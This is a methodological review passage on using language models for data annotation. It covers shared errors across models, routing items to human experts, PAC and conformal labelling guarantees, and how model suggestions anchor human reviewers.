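Agreement across repeated runs is a poor guide to which labels are wrong, because a model often repeats its mistakes. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) describes running a model five times and accepting labels that recur at least four times, but this would also accept a mistake that recurs that often. In *SpanUQ* (2026), people fact-checked 2,000 passages from Qwen3-14B's answers. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty scores, 78% were false, but so were 8.6% of those with low scores, because the model had made the same false claim in every run.

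A model can also give a high probability to a label that people would disagree about. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability that a news sentence is factual, the writer's opinion or a mixture. Five people had labelled each of the 3,575 sentences. When a model chose "factual" or "opinion", a higher probability generally meant that more people had chosen the same label. There was no such trend for "mixed", so a model's probability may indicate human agreement for some labels but not for others.

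### Using a verifier

A verifier is a model that reads an item and its label and judges whether the label is wrong. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had six models check labels that GPT-4o had given to texts and images. Models other than GPT-4o usually made the best use of human checking time, though GPT-4o was often close behind when it checked its own labels. Step-by-step reasoning helped with checking more consistently than with labelling, but it makes each check longer and therefore more expensive.

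*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains small models on a language model's labels, using a method that separates labels that are probably right from likely mistakes. It combines the labels from all its models into a confidence score and sends people a varied selection of the least certain items. In one test, on posts about disasters, people labelled 5% of the items and accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.2%, which removed about 14% of the errors.

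Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) use past mistakes more directly in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* When their system mislabels a training item, a model compares the item with two similar ones that the system labelled correctly and writes a rule to tell them apart. The system keeps a rule only if at least two errors support it. Three models then label each new item and give reasons, and a verifier chooses the final label. Across seven datasets, the system was 4.5 points more accurate than the best alternative. The rules also improve the three models' prompts, so the result doesn't show how many errors the verifier catches.

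*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that checking the 20% of translations from Pali with the highest risk scores would catch about 40% of major errors, and checking the riskiest 40% would catch 63%. A panel of language models decided what counted as an error, so these figures leave out errors that the panel missed.

### Agreement between models

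Researchers first studied agreement between different models as a way to choose whole tasks to automate. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) gave six models ten tasks that programmers and researchers had already labelled. Models agreed more with people on tasks where the three best models agreed more with one another (correlation 0.65). The table shows average alphas for three of the tasks.

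| Task | Between models | Between people and models | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Does a code change fix a warning? | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Is a summary of the code concise? | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Ahmed and colleagues suggested that if agreement between models (alpha) is above 0.5, a model can replace one of the people who label each item. At lower values, it should replace a person only on items where its token probability is high. They warned against replacing everyone, because GPT-4 sometimes disagreed with the majority of people even on its most confident labels.

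The 0.5 cut-off comes from the same ten tasks, four of which involve rating the same code summaries, so it needs testing on other tasks. The task about fixing warnings shows that low agreement between models can be a useful sign that their labels may be wrong. But the models also agreed strongly about which summaries were concise, even though they matched people's ratings poorly. Models that discuss their labels can also reach near-perfect agreement and still be wrong.

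A later study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), measured agreement item by item. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference labels were majority votes among 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. As in the tutoring study, they did worse where they disagreed, and their majority label was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. Checking every disputed item would catch about 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, but that means checking 68% of the items after paying for nine labels on every item.

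The items on which all nine models agreed are more worrying, because 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models had made their errors independently.

### When models make the same mistake

Two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with nine wrong options, the figure across 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

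*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate on legal questions, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Models share errors when they judge texts, as they do when they answer exam questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models chose correctly about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that the models err independently and 1 means that they always err on the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

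A formula from survey research converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The formula measures how much separate information the votes contain and does not predict accuracy.

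Some of the errors that models shared in Kohli's study may be defensible answers, because people often disagreed about the items too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Panels of people labelling the full set would be worth roughly 5.8.

Voting can still help a little. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but the best model alone reached 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the 72.0% by only 0.2 points. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also reports that a majority of models agrees with people better than the average model does.

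### An example with three models

Suppose three models answer yes or no for 1,000 items, and each is wrong on 100 of them. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.56, as in the test by Hossain and colleagues.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 830 |
| One wrong | 243 | 90 |
| Two wrong | 27 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 |
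| **Majority label wrong** | **28** | **80** |

A majority vote reduces the number of wrong labels from 100 to 28 if the errors are independent, but only to 80 if they are correlated.

Correlation between the models' errors has a larger effect on checking. If the errors are independent, experts who check all 270 disputed items correct 27 of the 28 wrong majority labels. If the errors are correlated, experts who check all 120 disputed items correct only 30 of the 80 wrong majority labels, because all three models agree on the other 50.

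Using models from different companies doesn't prevent them from making similar errors. In Kohli's study, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The cause is unclear, although similar training data and methods are an obvious possibility.

Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so their disagreement would also cast doubt on many correct labels.

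### Why confident labels need checking too

All these signals come from model output. If a wrong label has the same low score as thousands of right ones, no threshold can separate them, and only someone who reads the item and knows the right answer will find the error. An audit sample is a set of items that a team draws at random, with known probability, for experts to label. It has to include confidently labelled items, because checking only doubtful ones doesn't measure the error rate among the rest.

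In the example with correlated errors, experts could label 200 of the 880 unanimous items without seeing the models' answers. They would find about 11 errors, which would put the error rate among unanimous labels at roughly 3% to 9%. If the models' errors were independent, the experts would probably find none. Even among the Pali translations ranked in the least risky fifth, the panel found errors in 10%.

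An audit sample can't reveal a misunderstanding that the experts share with the models. It also finds only some of the errors, about 11 of 50 in this case, but those errors may have a common cause. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that reference label. A few such examples could be enough to show which codebook rule needs revising.

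## Sending easy items to the model and hard items to people

Routing means deciding item by item whether to accept the model's label or have a person label the item. Uncertainty scores and disagreement between models show where errors are more likely, but a team still has to choose how many items to send to people. Leaving out the model's own price, which is usually small, the cost per item is

cost = *h* × *c*ₕ + *e* × *c*ₑ

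where *h* is the share of items sent to people, *c*ₕ is the price of a human label, *e* is the share of items left with a wrong label and *c*ₑ is the cost of a wrong label.

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 articles. It is wrong on 1% of the 6,000 articles with the lowest uncertainty scores, 8% of the next 3,000 and 40% of the last 1,000. Experts charge $2 per label and make no mistakes.

| Articles sent to experts | Wrong labels left | Total cost if an error costs $20 | Total cost if an error costs $50 |
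|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | $14,000 | $35,000 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful | 300 | $8,000 | $17,000 |
| The 4,000 most doubtful | 60 | $9,200 | $11,000 |
| All 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If an error costs $20, the cheapest choice is to send experts only the 1,000 most doubtful articles. If it costs $50, it is to send them the 4,000 most doubtful. In general, an expert's label is worth buying when the model's probability of error on an article is above *c*ₕ/*c*ₑ, which is 10% in the first case and 4% in the second.

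Because researchers can rarely quantify the harm a wrong label does, many methods set a limit on the error rate and send people as few items as that limit allows.

### From CoAnnotating to CrowdAgent

In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) presented an early routing system for language models. They gave ChatGPT seven different prompts for each text, including a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a prompt that suggested an answer. They kept ChatGPT's majority label for texts that received nearly the same answer every time and sent texts with mixed answers to people.

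To test the labels, researchers trained the same small classifier on different mixtures of human and ChatGPT labels. For sorting news by topic, the classifier's F1 was 88.2 with human labels alone. It stayed at 88.2 when ChatGPT labelled the 40% of texts on which its answers were most consistent, but fell to 85.8 when ChatGPT labelled a random 40%. On two harder tasks, F1 fell even when ChatGPT labelled only the most consistent 20%. It dropped from 60.2 to 58.2 for tweets about abortion, and from 71.3 to 66.5 for spotting online conversations that were about to turn hostile.

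Qin and colleagues built on this idea with CrowdAgent, which brings people in over several rounds. On posts about disasters, its accuracy rose from 76.9% to 89.4% over eleven rounds, three of which used people. With the same share of human labels, CoAnnotating reached 83.6%.

The eleven rounds cost $12.43 in total. The three human rounds accounted for $8.10 of that and produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Each human round covered 5% of the posts and raised accuracy by nearly three percentage points, so more than half of the posts sent to people had probably been mislabelled.

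### A quick label, longer reasoning or a person

As a third option, some systems let a model reason for longer before it answers. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer. The system decides whether a photograph can be a product's main image. The photograph must satisfy eleven rules, such as having no added text and showing at least 75% of the product's front.

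Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can answer directly or reason first. Before choosing, a small neural network looks at the image and the product's description and estimates three probabilities: that the direct answer is right, that the reasoned answer is right, and that both are wrong. The router then works as follows:

1. If both answers are likely to be wrong, or neither is likely enough to be right, a person decides.
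2. Otherwise, the model reasons if the expected gain in accuracy is worth the extra computation.
3. In all remaining cases, the router accepts the direct answer.

The table shows results on 1,405 test images. The last column compares the computation used for reasoning with the amount needed to reason about every image.

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Sent to people (%) | Reasoning cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
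| Always answer directly | 68.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always reason | 69.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two answers, chosen with hindsight | 79.1 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Route by the model's stated confidence | 82.0 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Trained router | 82.8 | 21.7 | 66.2 |

The 82.8% overall accuracy counts every human label as correct. The automated labels alone were only about 78% accurate. Routing still helped, since having the model reason about every image and sending a random 21.7% to people would have given an overall accuracy of about 76%.

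The trained router was barely more accurate than routing by the model's stated confidence, with a difference well within the margin of error. Its main advantage was that it used less reasoning, but it needed 6,550 labelled training examples, whereas routing by confidence needed labels only to set its thresholds. Lyu and colleagues already had the training labels from the review they carry out before launching any such system. A team that had to buy them might do better with stated confidence.

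Both answers were wrong for 51% of the images sent to people and about 13% of the others. The latter make up almost a tenth of all the images, and choosing the other answer would not have corrected them. The shared errors were concentrated in matters of judgement, such as whether the product is the main focus of the photograph, and none were about whether a person appears in it. Clarifying the subjective rules might therefore help more than improving the router.

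### Double Triangle for historical documents

Yi uses disagreement between models, with no uncertainty score, to decide what people should check. The scheme, called Double Triangle Annotation, copies names, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories:

1. Two models from different companies read every field. If they agree, the system accepts their answer, and if they differ, a person settles it.
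2. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process separately.
3. A final reviewer settles any fields on which the two results still differ.

Yi tested the scheme on one page with about 380 fields. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the reference.

| Stage | Fields for a person to correct | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
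| Four models on their own | – | 0.044 to 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, with first person | 70 (18.4%) | 0.030 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, with second person | 100 (26.3%) | 0.008 |
| Final reviewer | 16 (4.2%) | 0.003 |

People made 186 corrections, about half the number of fields on the page. The final error rate is very low, but it comes from a single page, and the second person also did the final review. Both remaining errors involved misreadings that models shared. One involved a faint accent in the name Douvillé, and the other a line-break hyphen in Taibout that looked like a faded letter. The scheme is therefore too optimistic in assuming that models err independently.

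On a larger sample of 210 columns of text, the two pairs of models agreed on 80% and 75% of fields. Yi then kept only the 60 columns that met limits on length and agreement, where the pairs agreed on 88% and 86% of fields. The two people reviewed 12.4% and 14.4% of the fields in these columns, and the final reviewer corrected 7.2%. This lighter workload therefore applies to easier material.

A person checked one field from each of the 60 columns, chosen at random from the fields on which the models had agreed, and found no errors. This is encouraging, but a sample of 60 is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

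### Probably approximately correct labelling

None of these systems can guarantee an error rate below a chosen limit, and neither can a fixed threshold. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, tried accepting GPT-4o's labels whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10%. In the finished datasets, the share of wrong labels was 3.0% for the political bias of news articles, 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1% for headlines about global warming.

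Their own method, probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling, uses an audit sample to choose the threshold. The team first decides what share of wrong labels it can tolerate and how confident it wants to be of staying within that limit. It then follows these steps:

1. The model gives every item a label and an uncertainty score.
2. The team draws an audit sample at random, and experts label it.
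3. For each possible threshold, the team counts the audited items that have scores below it and wrong model labels. It divides this count by the size of the whole audit sample, because experts will label everything above the threshold.
4. From this share, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate of the finished dataset.
5. It raises the threshold until the bound would exceed the limit.
6. It accepts the model's labels below the threshold and sends the other items to experts.

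With the normal approximation and 95% confidence, the upper bound is

*k*/*n* + 1.645 × √[(*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*)/*n*]

where *n* is the size of the audit sample and *k* is the number of wrong labels below the threshold.

Suppose a team has 24,000 articles, audits 500 and sets the limit at 5%. The model mislabelled 80 of the 500, which are spread over the scores as follows.

| Accept scores up to | Audited articles accepted | Wrong labels among them | Upper bound for the dataset | Within 5%? |
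|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 2 | 0.9% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 240 | 8 | 2.5% | Yes |
| 0.20 | 300 | 18 | 4.97% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 360 | 27 | 7.1% | No |

The limit allows at most eighteen errors, since nineteen would give a bound of 5.2%. The team therefore accepts scores up to 0.20, which covers about 60% of the articles, or 14,400. Experts label the other 9,600 and the 300 audited articles below the threshold, for a total of 9,900 instead of 24,000, or 59% fewer.

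A larger audit sample lets the team accept more labels, because the bound is closer to the observed error rate. The same formula allows only 2 errors (2%) in 100 audited articles, but 85 (4.25%) in 2,000.

The normal approximation allows slightly too many errors. For 500 articles it allows 18, while an exact calculation allows 16. The approximation is worst when the audit finds no errors, because the formula gives an upper bound of zero even if the sample has only ten articles. A team with a small audit sample should use an exact method.

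### Why the guarantee holds

PAC labelling lets a team test many thresholds on the same audit sample without making each test stricter. Stricter tests are the usual remedy because, if a team tries a hundred thresholds, one of them might seem safe by luck.

Raising the threshold replaces expert labels with model labels. If the experts are always right, this can add errors to the dataset but never remove any. There is therefore a first threshold at which the true error rate goes above 5%, and at every lower threshold the rate is 5% or less.

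Suppose this first unsafe threshold is 0.24. The team can break the limit only if it accepts labels with scores of 0.24, and it accepts them only if its calculated upper bound there is 5% or less. Since the true error rate there is above 5%, that bound would be too low. A valid 95% upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time, so the team breaks the limit at most 5% of the time. This holds however many other thresholds the team tries, because only the bound at 0.24 matters.

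The guarantee holds even when the uncertainty scores are bad, because the proof doesn't require good ones. But if the scores are useless, wrong labels turn up even at low thresholds, and the team has to send most items to experts, which makes the method expensive.

### Savings on text tasks

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with GPT-4o. They used the model's stated confidence as the score and a stricter bound than the normal approximation. They ran each test 1,000 times with a 5% limit. The last column shows the error rate that 95% of runs stayed below.

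| Task | GPT-4o's own error rate | Expert labels saved | Error rate in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | Up to 4.1% |
| Headlines about global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | Up to 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | Up to 3.8% |

The savings are modest, since experts still had to label at least 70% of the items. GPT-4o made the fewest errors on the misinformation task but saved more work on the global warming task, so the savings depend on more than accuracy. Its stated confidence probably separated right labels from wrong ones less well on the misinformation task. With the normal approximation, the savings rose to between 16% and 32%, but the error rates in the last column rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%.

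When labeling articles for political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while a small trained router that chose between them for each article saved 42%. The router also learned a new uncertainty score, so some of the gain may come from better scores rather than the second model. These models are now old, and stronger ones should save more. If a model's error rate is already well below the limit, an audit can be enough to accept all its labels.

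*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the same three options as Wayfair's router. It accepts a quick answer below a first threshold, uses a reasoning model between the first and second thresholds, and asks a person above the second. With a 5% error limit, average error rates on five sets of exam, mathematics, logic and programming questions were between 3.3% and 4.5%, and costs fell by 46% to 86%. CoAnnotating exceeded the limit on the three sets used for comparison, even when tuned to the same target.

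The middle option helped on some tasks but not others. On programming questions, the full system saved 86% of the cost, while the reasoning model and people saved 75% without the quick model. On general exam questions, the full system saved 49.4%, and leaving out the reasoning model made almost no difference.

These cost figures are hard to apply to real projects because Zeng and colleagues priced an expert's answer the same as 32,768 tokens of model output. At one dollar per million tokens, that is about three cents. Real experts cost far more, so a project's savings would depend almost entirely on how many items it sends to people.

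The guarantee also needs more assumptions with two thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds can be the first to break the limit, so the simple argument for one threshold is no longer enough. The method assumes that the reasoning model is more accurate than the quick one, but at Wayfair, reasoning lowered accuracy from 90% to 84% in judging whether a photograph shows the right number of pieces.

### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

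PAC labelling limits the error rate across the whole dataset, including the items that experts labelled. In the example with 24,000 articles, a 5% limit allows 1,200 wrong labels. All of them could be among the 14,400 automated labels, which would make 8.3% of those labels wrong. If the model labelled only 20% of the articles, the same limit would allow a quarter of its labels to be wrong.

This is fine for a team that uses the whole dataset. It is a problem for one that uses the automated labels on their own, for example to train a classifier while the harder items remain unlabelled. Conformal labelling, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, limits the expected error rate among accepted labels:

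1. Experts label a random sample, and the team notes the uncertainty scores of the model's wrong labels.
2. For each remaining item, the team works out what share of these known errors have a lower score. This share, with a small correction for sample size and ties, is the item's *p*-value. It is close to zero if the model is more certain about the item than about almost any known error.
3. The team sorts the items by *p*-value and accepts as many as it can, starting with the lowest, while the estimated error rate among them stays within the limit.

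The estimated number of wrong labels among the accepted ones is

*m* × (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1) × *p*

where *m* is the number of remaining items, *n* is the number of items the experts labelled, *n*₀ is the number of those that the model got wrong and *p* is the highest accepted *p*-value. The first two terms estimate how many of the remaining labels are wrong, and *p* estimates what share of these errors have scores low enough to be accepted.

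In the example, *m* is 23,500, *n* is 500 and *n*₀ is 80. A score of 0.20 has a *p*-value of about 0.23, because 18 of the 80 known errors have lower scores. If labels with scores up to 0.20 are accepted, the formula estimates roughly 870 wrong labels among 14,100, or 6.2%, which exceeds a 5% limit. With a cutoff of 0.10, the estimate is about 3.7%. Conformal labelling would therefore stop between 0.10 and 0.20 and accept fewer labels than PAC labelling.

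Huang and colleagues tested the method on general exam questions, where Qwen3-32B got 21% of the answers wrong. With the error limit set at 10%, the method accepted 72% of the model's answers, and on average 10.0% of those were wrong. On medical exam questions, the model got 33% wrong, and the method accepted only 38% of its answers.

They also compared the two methods on labelling photographs, with both error limits set at 10%. On average, 9.9% of the labels that conformal labelling accepted were wrong, compared with 18.5% for PAC labelling at 90% confidence. The higher figure didn't breach PAC labelling's limit, which applied to the error rate across the whole dataset.

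Conformal labelling's guarantee is also weaker because it limits the average error rate over many possible samples, so any one project can exceed the limit. On the general exam questions, with 1,000 expert labels, the error rate exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, although it stayed below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With ten expert labels, one run in ten had an error rate above 21%. A team that needs to be confident about a single dataset should choose PAC labelling or set a stricter limit.

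Neither limit restricts which way the errors lean, so counts from the finished dataset may still need correction.

### Subgroups and new data

Both methods can meet an overall error limit and still mislabel many items of one kind. Suppose 2,400 of the 24,000 articles come from newspapers in a minority language. A 5% limit allows 1,200 wrong labels, so the model could mislabel half of the articles in that language without exceeding the limit.

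Huang and colleagues found a milder case in the exam questions. The accepted answers met a 10% limit overall but exceeded it for questions about machine learning. Running the method separately for each subject solved the problem.

Separate limits require enough expert labels in every group. A random audit of 500 articles would include only about 50 in the minority language. Even if the model had labelled all 50 correctly, its true error rate in that language could plausibly be almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below a 5% limit requires at least 59 audited articles from that group, and more if any of their accepted labels is wrong.

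Misleading scores can also waste expert time. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but certain about one group of items, and always right but uncertain about another. Experts would then label the whole second group, even though the model's labels there are already correct. Rescaling the scores separately for each group can reduce this waste. When Candès and colleagues did this for labels of political bias in articles, grouping the articles by their source's leaning, the savings rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

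The PAC guarantee covers only the dataset from which the team drew its audit sample, so it does not apply to new data such as next year's articles. Conformal labelling assumes that new items come from the same source as the audited ones.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They used the model's errors on ordinary photographs to decide which of its labels to accept for artificially brightened ones. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the error rate among accepted labels rose only to about 11.8%, above the 10% limit.

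Distorted photographs may be a fairly easy case, because a model is often less certain about them and the method then accepts fewer of its labels. A change that leaves the model confident is more dangerous. If the model confidently labels a new style of online protest as a street protest, its uncertainty scores will stay low while its errors increase. Experts should therefore audit a fresh sample from each new batch, and another whenever the provider updates the model or the team changes the prompt.

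### When experts are wrong or tired

Both guarantees treat the expert's label as correct. If experts would mislabel 4% of the articles, a dataset that meets the 5% limit could contain up to 9% wrong labels. When an expert rejects a correct label, the audit overstates the model's error rate and the team sends more work to people than it needs to.

Experts are also likely to be less reliable on the hard items they receive. The specialists in the study by Nakamura and colleagues often disagreed about the texts that divided the models most. Wayfair's human labels can be inconsistent too, especially for the subjective rules that caused most of the shared errors. If people were right on only 90% of the images they received, the router's overall accuracy would be 80.6% instead of 82.8%.

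Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, point out that even experts miss information in long documents such as clinical trial protocols, some of which run to more than 100 pages. When they created reference labels, they had people review the low-confidence cases and a random sample.

Routing may also make experts worse at their work, because it removes the easy items that would otherwise give them a rest. Yi added the second layer partly to catch mistakes caused by fatigue, but did not measure how tired the reviewers became. None of these studies compares experts' accuracy on a queue of hard items with their accuracy on an ordinary mixture.

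This effect could push the total error rate over the limit. In the example with 24,000 articles, the model mislabels about 3.6% of the dataset, and experts label 40% of it. If the experts are wrong on 2% of their articles, the total error rate is 4.4%. If hard items and fatigue raise the experts' error rate to 10%, the total is 7.6%. The audit sample wouldn't reveal this, because it contains an ordinary mix of items and the experts label it before they start on the long queue.

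A second expert can relabel a random part of the queue without seeing the first expert's labels, to measure how reliable those labels are. A team can also mix in some items whose labels the model was certain about. If these make up a fifth of the queue, the workload rises by a quarter, but reviewers get some easier items and the team can keep checking the labels it accepted from the model. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which items the model was certain about. Hiding the model's labels also keeps reviewers from anchoring on them.

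## What happens when people review a model's suggestions

Many annotation tools show the model's label and ask a person to accept or change it. This can save work, but reviewers may keep a label they would not have chosen on their own. Psychologists call this "anchoring", and medical researchers often use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on a machine's advice.

People can check a model's work in three ways. In independent labelling, a person sees only the item and the codebook. In review, the person also sees the model's label. In adjudication, the person sees two conflicting labels, perhaps from two different models, and decides between them.

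Only independent labelling gives sound evidence about the model's accuracy. Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 labels are wrong. An expert who labels the same articles unaided, and makes no mistakes, disagrees with the model 300 times, so the model scores 70%. If the expert instead reviews the model's labels and overlooks half of the wrong ones, the finished labels match the model's on 850 articles, and the model seems to score 85%, which is 15 points too high. The review still improves the dataset, raising the share of correct labels from 70% to 85%.

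Adjudication covers only items on which the two labels differ, so it misses errors that two models share. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method that treats agreement as a possible sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates its estimates of both as new judgements arrive.

### An experiment with 410 crowd workers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change people's labels. They collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt using a codebook of 20 themes that community workers had written, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

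One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", one as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one as labels already highlighted on the answer form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
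| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers spent longer on an excerpt when they saw suggestions (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54 without), though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers.

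GPT-4 seemed far more accurate when it was scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its average F1 was 0.79 against those labels, compared with 0.47 against labels from unaided workers. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers reviewed its own suggestions. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for a theme about trust in community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic, where it already matched the unaided workers well.

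The suggestions also changed which motives seemed common in the conversations. Unaided workers found only four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive. Workers who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions found 19, and data tied for second most common. A health department that relied on the reviewed labels might plan its next campaign around a motive that few people had mentioned.

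However, the experiment does not show that the reviewed labels are worse, because Schroeder and colleagues did not compare either set of labels with expert labels. Some of the additional labels may be right, since unaided workers often disagreed with one another and people who have many labels to consider tend to leave some out. Either way, an F1 of 0.79 is not a fair measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels it was scored against.

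### Where suggestions help

A language model's suggestions saved time in a study of experts who code news reports for the Global Terrorism Database. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the experts record nine facts, such as the country and the type of attack, for 212 sets of documents, each meant to cover a single event. The experts adopted 60% of the suggestions and needed 25% less time. They accepted 92% of the suggested countries but only 40% of the suggested locations, which could be anything from a region to a building.

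Anchoring probably explains only a small part of this adoption. Experts who had not seen the suggestions agreed with them more than 55% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with one another. Comparing this rate with the adoption rate is rough, because adopting a suggestion is different from matching it without seeing it. Experts also agreed with one another more when they saw suggestions. Gu and colleagues count this as a benefit, but anchoring would also increase agreement.

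The riskiest suggestions in this task are values for facts that the documents don't contain. When information such as a casualty count was missing, most of the models Gu and colleagues tested recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up a value. A reviewer can confirm a correct number by finding it in the documents, but has to read them in full to be sure a number is absent.

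The type of task may explain why these experts saved time and the crowd workers did not. Checking a suggested country against a news report is quicker than finding the country, but deciding whether a speaker mistrusts vaccines means reading the whole excerpt, with or without a suggestion. Other tasks with a lot of mechanical work show similar savings. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), analysing the grammar of sentences from scratch took annotators almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a program's analysis. Correcting the program's analysis also raised agreement between annotators without lowering quality.

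Higher agreement can be harmless if it concerns unimportant details. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them as normal or abnormal. Suggestions reduced the average time by 23% and made the annotations more consistent, while the variety of labels changed only slightly. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where events begin and end, though a subtler effect on the labels could easily go undetected in a study this small.

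Models can also find labels that people have missed. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe et al., 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to label sentences in eleven languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Measured against revised labels, the original human labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. For example, a model caught the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators had overlooked.

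People probably miss less in ordinary work than the low recall suggests. Gao and colleagues chose many of the sentences because a model and the original annotators disagreed on them, and they changed the rules before relabelling. The models also made mistakes, such as labelling the speaker as a parent because a sentence mentioned somebody's mom.

*Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* gives a cleaner example, because people had finished their work before they saw the model's. Graduate students recorded scan settings from brain-imaging papers with 94.2% accuracy, and a model reached 95.6%. Several rounds of human review raised the human figure to 99.6%, and people found the remaining errors only by checking where their answers differed from the model's. That check would have missed any errors that people and the model shared, so the true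 figure may be slightly lower.

### Do experts anchor less than crowd workers?

Experts can anchor on a language model's labels. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign any of 20 topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Measured against the experts' labels, the model's precision rose from 44% to 71%, an inflation similar to that in the crowd experiment. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

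The same experts had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage, and GPT-4's proposals had narrowed what two of them looked for. The two who saw the proposals agreed on 12 topics, most of them close to what GPT-4 had proposed, while the two who worked alone ended up with 27. When all four met to settle a final list, they included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

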